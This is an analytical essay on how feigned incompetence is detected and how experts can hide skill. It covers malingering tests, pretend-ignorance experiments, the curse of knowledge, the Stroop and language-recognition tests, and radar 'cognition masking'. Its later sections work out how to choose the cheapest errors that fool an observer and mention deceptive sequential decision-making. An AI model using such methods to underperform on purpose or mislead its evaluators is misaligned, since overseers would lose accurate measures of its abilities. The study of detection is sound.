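A warning may be enough to change a feigner's strategy. Orthey and colleagues told their students that tests would follow to check whether their colour blindness was genuine. Of the 79 who followed the instructions, 73 (92%) tried to mix right and wrong answers, compared with about half in earlier studies. The experiment had no unwarned group, so the warning may not account for the whole difference. Still, a test that detects only below-chance scores would have been of little use with these students.

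With better advice, a feigner could also pass the more elaborate checks. If they chose each answer by whether the last digit on a clock was even or odd, they would switch between answers at the right rate, and their choices would not depend on how solid the squares were. This would work for claimed colour blindness or complete amnesia, where real patients would have to guess, but it would fail badly on the TOMM, because most patients score far above 25.

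Some test designers try to hide the purpose of the test instead. Omer and Braw (2021), in *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)*, developed a pattern-memory test that examinees should be less likely to recognise as a check on their honesty. Its stages also let the examiner see how performance changes during the test. The test distinguished instructed feigners from honest participants adequately, though somewhat less well than the TOMM. Examiners can also look for suspicious results within ordinary memory tests. The multiple sclerosis study reported several such measures, which it described as less sensitive than separate tests.

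### How many of those flagged are feigning

As with the grip tests, most of the people who fail may be honest if feigning is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are feigning, and a test flags half of them and 10% of the honest people. It flags 50 feigners and 90 honest people, so only about 36% of those flagged are feigning.

The table applies the same calculation to the tests described above, using 50% as the midpoint of the laboratory range for below-chance scoring.

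| Method | Feigners flagged, of 100 | Honest people flagged, of 900 | Share of flagged people who are feigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the text | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Below-chance score, laboratory figures | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Amsterdam test, 84 or lower | 84 | 90 | 48% |
| Amsterdam test, 82 or lower | 67 | 45 | 60% |

The stricter Amsterdam cutoff halves the number of false positives but misses 33 feigners instead of 16. Which cutoff is better depends on whether it is worse to accuse an honest patient or to believe a feigner.

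If 40% of the people tested were feigning, 77% of those flagged in the first example would be feigners. The test would be no better, but the examiner would have had more reason to suspect feigning beforehand. Failing that test multiplies the odds of feigning by a likelihood ratio of 5 (50% divided by 10%), whatever the odds were before.

Failing a second, equally accurate test would multiply the odds by 5 again, raising the probability from 36% to about 74% in the example. This assumes the two results are independent among honest people and among feigners. An honest patient who is confused or exhausted may well fail both tests for the same reason, so the second failure would add little evidence of feigning.

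Tests of the same kind don't always agree either. The Medical Symptom Validity Test is a shorter version of the Word Memory Test, and both are designed to detect poor effort. According to *Joint Factor Performance Validity?*, the shorter test's sensitivity in predicting the longer test's result was between 50% and 62%. Because the comparison was with another test rather than with people known to be feigning, it isn't clear which test was wrong when they disagreed.

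### From a low score to intent

A below-chance score is good evidence that something is making the person's answers systematically wrong, but it doesn't establish what. Steffens and colleagues note that faulty equipment or mistakes by the examiner or the listener can also produce one. If the examiner reads the answer key the wrong way round, an honest listener with good hearing will score close to zero. So will a patient who thinks the task is to point to the new drawing instead of the familiar one. The examiner can check for these mistakes by repeating the instructions and testing the equipment.

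Knowing that an error was deliberate isn't enough to know why the person made it. *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* cites the psychiatric manual DSM-5, which defines malingering as consciously faking or exaggerating symptoms because of an external incentive, such as compensation or avoiding prosecution. An examiner needs other evidence to show that the person had such an incentive and acted on it.

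A person can also exaggerate a real impairment. As in the earlier example of 30 right answers out of 100, a below-chance score doesn't show how much the person knows. Someone who scored 18 out of 50 might have scored only about 32 by answering honestly, which is still far below the TOMM's cutoff.

In the colour-blindness experiment, Orthey and colleagues checked whether the participants could identify the green square. They told the students that the assessment was over and asked them to pick it honestly 20 more times, and nobody made a mistake. The same check would be less conclusive for a claimant with money at stake, who has every reason to keep making errors.

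## Imitating a real beginner

An expert can work out what they would do if they lacked their expertise, and then do that instead of adding errors to their own play. If the imitation were perfect, the expert would fail the same questions as novices and hesitate in the same places, so no observer could tell them apart.

Imitating a beginner is difficult because the expert still has the knowledge. Someone who has found out about their own surprise party has the same problem. To fool their friends, they need to know where they would have looked first and how long they would have taken to recover from the surprise.

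### Playing with the answer in view

In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) tested how well people can do this by having 1,001 adults play games online. Five hundred played Battleship on a five-by-five grid that hid a submarine three squares long and two patrol boats of two squares each. The other 501 played Hangman, guessing the letters of a hidden word from its length and a category such as fruits or US states.

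Everyone played five normal games and five pretend games, in random order. In the pretend games, the solution stayed on the screen. Crosses marked the ships in Battleship, and Hangman players also had to type the word before they started. Players earned a bonus for finishing normal games in few guesses. In pretend games, they earned it if their guesses and timing resembled those of people who didn't have the solution. The number of guesses no longer affected their pay, so, unlike a pool hustler, they lost no money by missing.

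A Battleship player who clicked only on the crosses marking the ships would finish in seven clicks, and one who clicked at random would need about 23 on average. Players averaged 15.83 clicks in pretend games and 16.05 in normal ones, a difference well within chance. The pretend average included 20 people who never missed. Without them, the averages were 16.11 for pretend games and 15.94 for normal ones.

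Hangman players made slightly too many mistakes when pretending, guessing 2.80 wrong letters per game against 1.94 in normal games. But they made more mistakes on the words that were harder in normal games. Across words, the typical number of mistakes in pretend games had a correlation of 0.97 with the typical number in normal games.

The pretenders also missed in sensible places. The researchers ranked every available guess by its probability of success, given what a player without the solution would have known at that point. Pretenders' guesses were much better than random by this measure. Deliberate hits could have explained that, but the misses alone were still better than random.

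The imitation extended to what players did after finding a patrol boat. The game didn't announce when a ship had sunk, so two adjacent hits could have been a whole patrol boat or part of the submarine. When normal players hadn't yet found the submarine, 52% of their next clicks checked for a third square, compared with 4% when they had. Pretenders could see that the ship was a patrol boat, but 22% of their next clicks still made this unnecessary check when the submarine was supposed to be missing, compared with 4% when it wasn't.

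The pretenders also imitated hesitation. Normal players made successful guesses faster than unsuccessful ones, slowed down on the guess after a hit, and took longest when their uncertainty was moderate. All three patterns appeared in the pretend games, although the pretenders had nothing to be uncertain about.

### What pretenders got wrong

The imitation was still imperfect. Pretenders' guesses were moderately less rational than normal players' guesses in Battleship and slightly less rational in Hangman. The table shows differences in timing and in how much each player's results varied.

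| | Battleship, normal | Battleship, pretend | Hangman, normal | Hangman, pretend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved on hits compared with misses | 109 ms | 293 ms | 386 ms | 297 ms |
| Extra time on the guess after a hit, compared with after a miss | 182 ms | 236 ms | 986 ms | 667 ms |
| Standard deviation of misses across one player's games | 2.60 | 1.61 | 2.65 | 1.53 |

In Battleship, pretenders exaggerated the timing patterns, like actors overplaying a part. In Hangman they didn't.

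In both games, the pretenders' results varied too little. A normal player sometimes gets lucky and sometimes has a terrible game, but pretenders kept playing games of about average length. In Hangman, they made too few mistakes on DALAI LAMA, which normal players found very hard, and too many on easy answers such as ELEVEN and IOWA. Pretenders' sequences of guesses were also more repetitive in both games. In Hangman, they tended to open with the same letter whatever the word's category and length, and they relied more on letters that are common in English.

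A mistaken idea of what chance looks like could explain some of this. The students who feigned colour blindness had a similar problem when they tried to answer at random. But if the same mistaken idea caused both kinds of uniformity, players whose guesses were more repetitive should also have had games of more similar length. Mazor and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction. They suggest that players were also wrong about how they themselves would have played.

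Pretenders failed most clearly when they had to finish a Hangman game already under way. The category was fruit and the board showed _A_A_A, which fits both BANANA and PAPAYA. Among normal players, 90% guessed B or N next, presumably because they thought of BANANA. Among pretenders, 78% of those who knew the word was BANANA did the same, but only 29% of those who knew it was PAPAYA did. Many of the others in the PAPAYA group chose letters that fit neither word. They seem to have realised that they should avoid P, but not that a normal player would have thought of BANANA at once.

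That one guess can provide a lot of evidence to an observer who knows the hidden word and how often pretenders choose B or N. A pretender's guess provides about 0.06 nats of expected evidence when the word is BANANA and about 1.06 nats when it is PAPAYA. The PAPAYA figure is nearly three times as much as for an answer from the expert in the first section who made no attempt to hide. Starting from even odds, an observer who saw five independent guesses of this kind would reach odds of at least 20 to 1 about 85% of the time.

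A second word pair gave a similar result. With HA on the board and "body part" as the category, 75% of normal players guessed N or D, the remaining letters of HAND. Among pretenders, 79% of those who knew the word was HAND did the same, compared with 39% of those who knew it was HAIR.

Mazor and colleagues suggest that people have some insight into how they choose between options, but little into how the options occur to them. The rules of Battleship define every possible arrangement of ships, so a pretender can reason about which arrangements a normal player would consider. In Hangman, a player has to come up with candidate words, and a pretender may not be able to predict which words would have occurred to them.

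### Simulating or ignoring

Mazor and colleagues can't rule out that the pretenders managed to ignore the solution and play normally, rather than simulating ignorance, but they think this unlikely. The solution was always visible, and trying to suppress a thought often makes it more intrusive. Only 32 Battleship players and 10 Hangman players mentioned suppression when asked how they had done the task, and the main results held when these players were excluded.

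The lack of variation is better evidence. Someone who successfully ignored the crosses would have had lucky and unlucky games like anyone else. If they had ignored them only partly, their guesses should have been more varied, because what they knew would have affected each game differently. The researchers conclude that pretenders followed a simplified model of their own thinking, which included its obvious features but not its irregularities.

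### Judges and a classifier

After playing, the participants watched replays of other people's games and tried to identify the pretenders. In Battleship they saw pairs of games and knew that one player in each pair had been pretending. In Hangman they judged one game at a time, and each had a 50% chance of being a pretend game. They were right 51% of the time in both, which was not significantly better than guessing. They had just played both kinds of game themselves, so inexperience with the task doesn't explain the result. Players who fooled more judges were no better at spotting pretenders.

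A simple statistical classifier did better, with 72% accuracy in Battleship and 60% in Hangman. It used only three numbers from each game: the typical decision time, a score for how good the guesses were, and the number of irrational guesses.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because choosing between two games is easier than judging one alone. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, 72% on pairs corresponds to about 66% on single games. Neither result would justify much confidence about a particular person. If verdicts are right 60% of the time for both pretenders and real beginners, a verdict of "pretending" multiplies the odds that the player is pretending by only 1.5.

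The judges and the classifier assessed each player from one game, so they could not use the lack of variation between games. The size of that effect suggests that about three in four Battleship players varied less between games when they pretended. An observer who saw several games from each player might therefore do better than the classifier.

### Hiding a fact and hiding a skill

The participants were hiding a fact they had learned moments earlier, not a skill built over years. They kept their usual ability at Battleship or Hangman and only had to play as they would have without that fact. About half had played five normal games just before pretending, although the main results also held for people who pretended first.

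An expert who hides a skill has to imitate someone who thinks differently. A chess master can pretend not to have noticed a winning move, but then has to choose another one. Years of play have shaped which moves look attractive to the master, and a novice might be drawn to one the master would never consider. The PAPAYA result suggests that choosing as a novice would is the difficult part, since those players couldn't predict what they would have thought of without knowing one particular word.

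### Why experts misjudge beginners

Researchers have studied a related problem by asking informed people to predict what less informed people think. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989), 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's 1980 earnings. Other participants saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and estimated the first group's average prediction. Their estimates were biased towards the actual earnings.

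One report shows how this could happen. It mentioned that an acquisition had reduced a company's earnings by about 30 cents a share in 1979, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. To a reader who knows about the rise, the remark looks like an obvious clue, but to anyone else it is one detail among many.

Camerer and colleagues call this bias the curse of knowledge and describe it with a weighted average. Let $X$ be the quantity to predict, $I_0$ what the uninformed person knows, and $I_1$ everything the informed person knows. The informed person's estimate of the other's prediction is

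$$wE(X\mid I_1)+(1-w)E(X\mid I_0)$$

With $w=0$, they allow fully for the difference in knowledge. With $w=1$, they assume that everyone knows what they know.

Some participants earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the right answer, but their estimates were still biased. Telling people the right answer after each company didn't help either. The bias fell by about half when participants traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active. Someone hiding a skill usually has no such market to reduce their bias.

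The same formula shows how the bias might affect an imitation. Suppose the expert takes the earlier test of 20 easy and 20 hard questions and tries to match the novice's accuracy on each kind, but estimates that accuracy with a bias of $w$.

| Bias, $w$ | Easy questions right, of 20 | Hard questions right, of 20 | Total right | Expected evidence from the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect imitation) | 18.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 0 nats |
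| 0.3 | 18.5 | 9.9 | 28.4 | 1.7 nats |
| 0.6 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 32.9 | 6.8 nats |
| 1 (no concealment) | 19.8 | 19.0 | 38.8 | 20.7 nats |

Even a biased imitation of a beginner can hide expertise better than random errors do, while giving up fewer right answers. With a bias of 0.3, the expert does better on the hard questions than a beginner would, but the evidence multiplies the odds of "expert" by only about 6. The expert who guessed on 51% of the questions gave up more right answers, but the evidence still multiplies the odds by about 13,000.

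This calculation depends on the expert knowing which questions novices find hard. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023), participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated how many novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates worse. The researchers attribute this to a loss of useful cues to difficulty, not to people relying too heavily on their own experience. People may no longer be able to tell a question that has become easy for them from one that always was.

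Experts also misjudge how long beginners take. Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn simple tasks on it, such as saving a voicemail message. According to the training company OpenSesame, the more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the time. An expert who slowed down to what seemed a beginner's pace might therefore still be too fast.

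Remembering their own early days may not help experts much, because people also misremember what they used to think, a tendency called hindsight bias. In an early study discussed in Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall the probabilities they had given to possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China. People tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Camerer and colleagues cite a similar effect among doctors, who, after hearing the outcome of a case, thought the disease had been easier to diagnose than it was. According to Mazor and colleagues, hindsight bias persists even when researchers tell people to overcome it.

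Knowledge can also affect what people do. Camerer and colleagues describe bargaining experiments in which only one side knew how much money there was to divide. The informed players should have made the same offer whatever the amount, so that the offer revealed nothing, but they offered more when there was more to divide. Some may have wanted to be fair, but their offers still revealed information they would have earned more by hiding.

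These biases would make an expert's imitation too good, but pretenders in the experiments sometimes played too well and sometimes too badly. They underestimated how hard DALAI LAMA was, as the curse of knowledge predicts, but overestimated how hard ELEVEN was. Overall, they made too many mistakes in Hangman. Many people who feign memory loss also do worse than real patients. So an expert can't correct for the curse of knowledge just by making a few more errors everywhere.

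### Skills that are hard to switch off

Even an expert who knew exactly what a novice would do might be unable to do it, because some parts of a skill operate without intention, like the involuntary push of the leg in Hoover's sign.

Reading is a familiar example. In the Stroop test, people have to name the ink colour of words that spell a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. Fluent readers find this hard because they read the word whether they want to or not, while someone who can't read has no such conflict.

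*Failure to inhibit the reading response on the Stroop Test* (2004) describes six patients who said they couldn't read at all. When asked to name the ink colours of printed words, all six mistakenly read some of the words aloud. Five were also much slower than when they named colours without conflicting words, which suggests that they were trying not to read.

Reading a word aloud is excellent evidence that someone can read. But the researchers already suspected these patients because they had failed other tests of effort, and six cases can't show how many pretenders the method would miss. A careful pretender might avoid reading aloud, and then the delay would be the only sign that they could read.

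According to a popular story, American agents used the Stroop test during the Cold War to identify Russian spies, who were slow to name the ink colour of Russian words for colours. *Detecting concealed language knowledge via response times* (Lukács, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody has validated the test for this purpose and that it is easy to fake. The paper introduces a new test.

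In the new test, each round uses two real words from the language that the person denies knowing and four made-up words that resemble them. The words appear one at a time in random order. The person presses one key for the target, which is one of the real words, and another key for everything else, including the second real word. That second word looks like another made-up word to someone who doesn't know the language, but a speaker recognises it as a real word like the target, which makes it harder to press the non-target key.

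The conflict also increases because both real words have meanings such as "true" or "meaningful", and because the test mixes in words from a language the person admits to knowing. Words that suggest meaning share a key with the target, while words that suggest nonsense, such as "fake", share the other key. In the first two experiments, speakers were on average between 43 and 157 milliseconds slower to respond to the second real word than to the other items with the same key.

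The next three experiments compared speakers with people who didn't know the language, and offered both groups a bonus for escaping detection. The table includes all participants. Its third column is based on comparing randomly chosen pairs, as in the colour-blindness experiment, so 50% would again mean the test was no better than chance.

| Language tested | Speakers and non-speakers | Speaker showed the larger delay | Speakers detected | Non-speakers wrongly flagged |
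|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian, native | 50 and 50 | 99% | 92% | 0% |
| Polish, native | 50 and 50 | 98% | 90% | 2% |
| Russian, native | 130 and 70 | 93% | 85% | 4% |
| German, second language | 41 and 33 | 69% | 59% | 21% |

This directly tests a skill acquired over many years, and it worked very well for native languages. The last two columns are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that best separated these particular groups. The German result was much weaker. If one suspect in ten spoke German as a second language, only about 24% of those flagged would be speakers, compared with about 70% for the Russian test. Some volunteers may have exaggerated their German, since 14 of the 41 scored too low on a vocabulary test to count as proficient.

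A suspect can't beat the test by responding slowly to everything, because it compares their response times for real and made-up words. They would have to slow down on the made-up words alone, by about as much as they involuntarily slow down on a real one, with only one second for each response. Earlier research found that similar tests are hard to fake, but Lukács and colleagues caution that a highly motivated spy might do better than their volunteers. The test shows only that someone recognises the words, which is weak evidence of how well they speak the language.

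### Automatic perception in chess

Chess experts perceive some relations between pieces without trying. Leiter Reports (2015), a philosophy blog, describes an experiment in which players saw a small section of a board with a king and one or two enemy pieces, and had to decide whether the king was in check. Adding the second enemy piece made little difference to experts, which suggests they took in the position as a whole. Weaker players seemed to examine the pieces one by one.

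In another part of the experiment, one of two attackers was red, and players had to consider only that piece. When the other piece was giving check, experts took longer to see that the red one wasn't. They couldn't completely ignore the second piece, just as a reader can't ignore a colour word.

In *Playing chess unconsciously*, Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009) briefly showed players a chess position before each one they responded to, and masked it so that players weren't aware of what they had seen. Experts responded faster when both positions contained a check or neither did, but novices showed no such effect. An expert would find this hard to hide, because they wouldn't know which responses to slow down. Adding random delays to all of them would only increase the number of trials an observer needed to detect the effect.

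Kiesel and colleagues cite research showing that skilled players also take in more of the board with each fixation, or pause of the gaze. In a check-detection task, experts needed fewer fixations than weaker players, and a larger share of them fell between the pieces instead of on them.

But the players in these chess experiments were all trying to do well, and there appears to be no direct test of whether such signs would expose an expert pretending to be a novice. The results are also group averages, and a difference between groups may be too small or too variable to identify one person. People can choose where to look, so an expert could probably imitate a novice's gaze by looking at one piece after another, but it would be harder to stop noticing the pieces nearby.

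## The cheapest way to do worse

Even an expert who could imitate a novice perfectly might prefer not to, because some errors do the expert much more harm than others. Missing a shot in a $1 game costs a hustler almost nothing, but the same miss in the $20 game that follows loses the money they came for. So the expert has to decide how much evidence of skill they can safely leave, then find the errors least harmful to them that reduce it to that level.

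Suppose an expert makes 40 decisions in front of an observer. If right, 30 of them earn $1 each and the other ten earn $20 each. A wrong decision earns nothing. The table applies the formula for expected evidence to each kind of decision.

| | 30 decisions worth $1 | 10 decisions worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy at full effort | 90% | 90% |
| Novices' accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Evidence of expertise at full effort | 6.8 nats | 3.7 nats |
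| Cost of matching the novices | $9 | $80 |
| Cost per nat removed | $1.33 | $22 |

With full effort, the expert earns $207 on average. Matching the novices on everything would reduce that by $89, and nearly all of the loss would come from the decisions that contain less of the evidence.

An expert who errs only on the $1 decisions gives up $9, but their results on the $20 decisions still give a likelihood ratio of about 40 in favour of expertise. An observer who initially thought that one stranger in ten was an expert would now put the probability at about 82%. The expert's accuracy also rises from 60% on the $1 decisions to 90% on the $20 ones, which is odd because real novices do slightly worse on the $20 decisions. A novice would get nine or more of the ten $20 decisions right only about 1% of the time.

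### Choosing which errors to make

The expert can do better than match the novices completely on one kind of decision and ignore the other. Let $n_i$ be the number of decisions of kind $i$, $v_i$ the value of getting one right, $s_i$ the expert's accuracy at full effort and $q_i$ the novices' accuracy. The expert chooses the accuracy to show, $p_i$, so as to minimise the performance cost

$$\sum_i n_i v_i (s_i-p_i)$$

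while keeping the total expected evidence, $\sum_i n_i D_i$, at or below some limit $B$. Here $D_i$ is the expected evidence per decision of kind $i$, which depends on $p_i$ and $q_i$.

At the cheapest solution, every kind of decision on which the expert holds back satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=c\,v_i$$

where $c$ is the same for all of them and depends on the limit. The left side measures how far the expert stays above the novices, in log odds. This distance should be proportional to the stakes, so the expert should stay 20 times as far above the novices on the $20 decisions as on the $1 ones.

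| Limit on evidence | Resulting odds of "expert", from even odds | Accuracy on $1 decisions | Accuracy on $20 decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (10.5 nats left) | 35,000 to 1 | 90% | 90% | $0 |
| 5 nats | 148 to 1 | 74% | 90% | $5 |
| 3 nats | 20 to 1 | 62% | 86% | $15 |
| 1 nat | 2.7 to 1 | 61% | 72% | $45 |
| 0 nats | 1 to 1 | 60% | 50% | $89 |

On the $1 decisions, the expert's first errors remove about 1.8 nats of evidence each, at a cost of 56 cents per nat. On the $20 decisions, the first errors remove 2.2 nats each, at about $9 per nat. Each further error of the same kind removes less, because the expert's accuracy is getting closer to the novices'. Erring on the $20 decisions makes sense only once accuracy on the $1 decisions has fallen to about 63%.

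The last three nats account for $74 of the $89 that perfect concealment costs, so an expert who only needs to leave the observer in some doubt can save most of that money. How much the expert should conceal depends on how much they gain from the observer's mistake, which may include winnings from later games.

### An observer who suspects nothing

These prices are for fooling an informed observer. An observer who expects only honest experts is much cheaper to fool, because every error on a $1 decision removes the full 1.8 nats, however many errors the expert has already made. About six such errors cancel all 10.5 nats, for $6 instead of $89.

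An expert who makes nine errors and matches the novices on the $1 decisions misleads this observer, who on average judges the record nearly 300 times more probable from a novice than from an expert. The informed observer judges the same record 40 times more probable from an expert than from a novice.

### What choices reveal

Engineers have studied a similar trade-off in radar. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) ask how a smart sensor can hide its strategy "by acting dumb". The sensor is a cognitive radar, which adjusts its signal to the movements of its target. The crew of a hostile aircraft can manoeuvre in various ways, record how the radar adjusts, work out what it is optimising, and then jam it more effectively. To prevent this, the radar can respond less well than it could.

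The aircraft's method comes from revealed preference, an approach in economics where researchers infer people's preferences from what they buy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) traces the approach to the economist Paul Samuelson.

A shopper spends $12 a day on tea and coffee. On Monday, a packet of tea costs $1 and a packet of coffee $2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. The shopper buys two packets of tea and five of coffee on Monday, then five of tea and two of coffee on Tuesday. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $9 on Monday, so the shopper apparently prefers Monday's. But Monday's basket would also have cost only $9 on Tuesday, which suggests the opposite preference. If the shopper always wants more of both, no consistent set of preferences can explain these purchases.

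A second shopper buys eight packets of tea and two of coffee on Monday, then two of tea and eight of coffee on Tuesday. Either basket would have cost $18 on the other day, which was more than the shopper could spend. Their purchases are consistent because they never turned down a basket they could afford and later chose it.

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, turns this reasoning into a general test. A utility function gives each basket a score, and the theorem says when some utility function can explain a whole series of purchases. This is possible exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k>0$ for each day such that, for every pair of days $k$ and $s$,

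$$\phi_s-\phi_k-\lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_k)\le 0$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the list of prices on day $k$, $\beta_k$ is the basket bought, $\phi_k$ is the basket's score, and $\lambda_k$ is how much an extra dollar would have added to that score. Under the inequality, another day's basket can outscore day $k$'s by at most $\lambda_k$ times its extra cost at day $k$'s prices. An observer can check all the inequalities at once with standard linear programming software.

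Many utility functions usually fit the same purchases. Suppose the second shopper really wants to maximise $\sqrt{\text{tea}}+\sqrt{\text{coffee}}$. Both baskets then score 4.24, and an extra dollar would have added about 0.177. Since Tuesday's basket would have cost $6 more on Monday, the left side of the inequality is 4.24 − 4.24 − 0.177 × 6, or −1.06. This is below the limit of 0, so the shopper's real utility function passes the test.

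Pattanayak and colleagues use the term "feasibility margin" for this distance from failing. A function with a large margin lies well inside the set of functions that fit the data, so an observer who has to pick one function from the set is more likely to pick something close to it. A function with a margin of zero lies on the edge of the set.

### Reducing the margin

The second shopper can hide their real preferences by reacting less to prices. In the table, they still spend $12 each day, and Tuesday's basket is the mirror image of Monday's. The cost of hiding is the amount they could lose each day and still be just as satisfied, if they spent the rest as they liked.

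| Monday's basket | Cost per day | Margin | Share of margin removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tea, 2 coffee | $0 | 1.06 | 0% |
| 7 tea, 2.5 coffee | $0.09 | 0.57 | 46% |
| 6 tea, 3 coffee | $0.34 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 5 tea, 3.5 coffee | $0.76 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 4 tea, 4 coffee | $1.33 | 0 | 100% |

When the shopper buys anything other than the best basket, the value of an extra dollar depends on which good they spend it on. The table therefore uses the slopes of the utility function at the basket bought, instead of $\lambda_k$ times the prices. *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021), an earlier version of the radar work, also uses these slopes. At the best basket, the two methods give the same values.

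Giving up one packet of tea for half a packet of coffee costs 9 cents and removes nearly half of the margin. Near the best choice, the cost of a change grows with the square of its size, so a small change costs almost nothing, but the margin starts to fall immediately. Every error in the example with 40 decisions had a fixed cost, whereas an expert who can adjust their behaviour gradually can start with smaller, cheaper changes.

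In the last row, the shopper buys the same basket whatever the prices are. They look like someone who hasn't noticed that the prices changed.

### Masking a radar

In the radar problem, the aircraft's manoeuvres play the part of the prices. The basket is the precision with which the radar measures different components of the aircraft's motion, and a limit on overall tracking precision serves as the budget. If $\beta_k^*$ is the radar's best response to the manoeuvre $\alpha_k$, Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper chooses responses $\beta_k$ that minimise the total loss

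$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[u(\beta_k^*)-u(\beta_k)\right]$$

subject to the budget, $\alpha_k\cdot\beta_k\le 1$, and to a limit on the margin:

$$M(\beta)\le(1-\eta)\,M(\beta^*)$$

This problem has the same form as the expert's, with the margin in place of the expected evidence. The masking parameter $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the margin that the radar has to remove. At 0 the radar gives its best responses. One passage of the paper reverses the scale, but 1 means the most masking in the formula, the graphs and Krishnamurthy's monograph.

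The radar can usually find only a local solution, meaning one that small changes can't improve. The software may therefore miss a way of masking that reduces performance less.

The definition of the margin matters more here than in the shopper example, where there are only two days and both inequalities have the same amount to spare. Fifty manoeuvres give 2,450 inequalities, and the amounts differ. The 2022 paper describes the margin as the distance from failing the test, which suggests the smallest of these amounts, but its formula takes the largest. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) uses the smallest in a related problem. Meeting a limit on the smallest amount should require a much smaller loss of performance, because only one inequality has to be close to failing.

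That related problem reverses what the observer knows. The observer sets the decision-maker's utility function and tries to discover the budget. To hide the budget, the decision-maker departs from it, and the loss in performance is the sum of the squared departures. A shopper could similarly overspend so that nobody learns how much they can afford.

### The simulations

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated a radar's responses to 50 random manoeuvres, with four components in each manoeuvre and response. They also simulated a radar that divides its beam among four targets while an observer who knows the utility function tries to infer the limit on beam intensity. The loss rose with $\eta$ in both tasks, and the researchers conclude that a small deliberate loss is enough to largely hide the radar's strategy.

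The tea and coffee example gives a reason to expect this, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. The paper graphs the losses but doesn't translate them into tracking errors or anything else a radar operator would care about. A utility function has no natural unit, so a loss that looks small on one scale may look large on another.

The first task used two utility functions: the sum of the square roots of the response's four components, and the sum of the components' squares. The sum of squares needed changes about ten times smaller for the same amount of masking. But the masking procedure assumes that extra precision brings diminishing returns, which is not true of a sum of squares, so the tenfold difference is weak evidence.

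### When the observer's measurements are noisy

If the aircraft measures the radar's responses imperfectly, even a radar that always responds in the best way may seem to break some of Afriat's inequalities. The aircraft therefore calculates the smallest adjustment that would make the data fit some utility function. If measurement noise alone would rarely require such a large adjustment, the aircraft concludes that the radar isn't maximising any utility function.

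The observer chooses what counts as rare by setting a significance level. At a level of 5%, a radar that really is maximising a utility function has at most a 5% chance of receiving the wrong verdict. The radar benefits from this mistake, so Pattanayak and colleagues choose responses that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[u(\beta_k^*)-u(\beta_k)\right]-wP$$

where $P$ is the probability that the noisy data will seem to contradict the radar's own utility function, and $w$ is the weight given to masking. With $w=0$ the radar gives its best responses. As $w$ grows without limit, it gives the same response to every manoeuvre, like the shopper who always buys four packets of each.

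The researchers tried weights from 1 to 100,000 and significance levels of 5%, 10% and 20%. Both $P$ and the loss increased with the weight. An observer with a lower significance level was harder to confuse, since they needed stronger evidence before deciding that the radar wasn't maximising anything. The researchers again conclude that a small sacrifice in the radar's performance greatly weakens the observer's test.

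But a high $P$ doesn't mean that the observer is usually wrong, because $P$ concerns only the radar's own utility function, while the observer tests whether any utility function fits. The shopper who always buys four packets of each could just want equal amounts of tea and coffee. As long as the radar's altered responses fit some utility function, the observer has at most a 5% chance of deciding that the radar isn't maximising one.

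So this kind of masking can hide what a radar is optimising without making the radar look unable to optimise. For an expert who wants to pass for a novice, that would be only a partial success, like a chess master who wants to look barely able to play but only disguises their preferred style.

### An observer who expects masking

The radar results also depend on what each side knows. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer doesn't know the radar might be masking its strategy, while the radar knows which test the observer uses. They show how to adapt the method to other tests, but the radar must still know which one is used. If the observer's measurements contain fixed errors that the radar doesn't know about, the guaranteed amount of masking falls as those errors grow.

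In the example with 40 decisions, suspicion raised the cost of removing all the evidence from $6 to $89. An observer who suspected a radar of masking could also learn a great deal by working backwards. For each utility function the radar might have, they could calculate the responses that Theorem 2 prescribes and compare them with the responses they saw. Without noise, the masking would protect the radar only if different utility functions led to the same responses.

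The shopper can sometimes pass as honest. Someone who buys six packets of tea and three of coffee on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, makes the same purchases as an honest shopper who maximises tea multiplied by coffee, so no observer could use those purchases to tell them apart. But if the prices changed again, the first shopper would have to keep copying the second to avoid detection. A low margin doesn't guarantee that they will, just as getting a novice's total score doesn't guarantee making a novice's pattern of errors.

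*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that make a sequence of decisions while an adversary tries to infer their rewards. One of its three methods, equivocal deception, aims for this kind of ambiguity, so that the real reward and a false one both explain the system's behaviour. Another method leads the adversary to a particular false conclusion, and the third to any false conclusion at all. For each method, the paper gives a mathematical bound on how much reward the system loses.

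If both sides anticipate each other, the problem becomes a game. The 2022 radar paper suggests one in which the observer commits to a strategy first and the radar then responds, but leaves it for future work, partly because such a game may not have a single stable solution in which neither side randomises.

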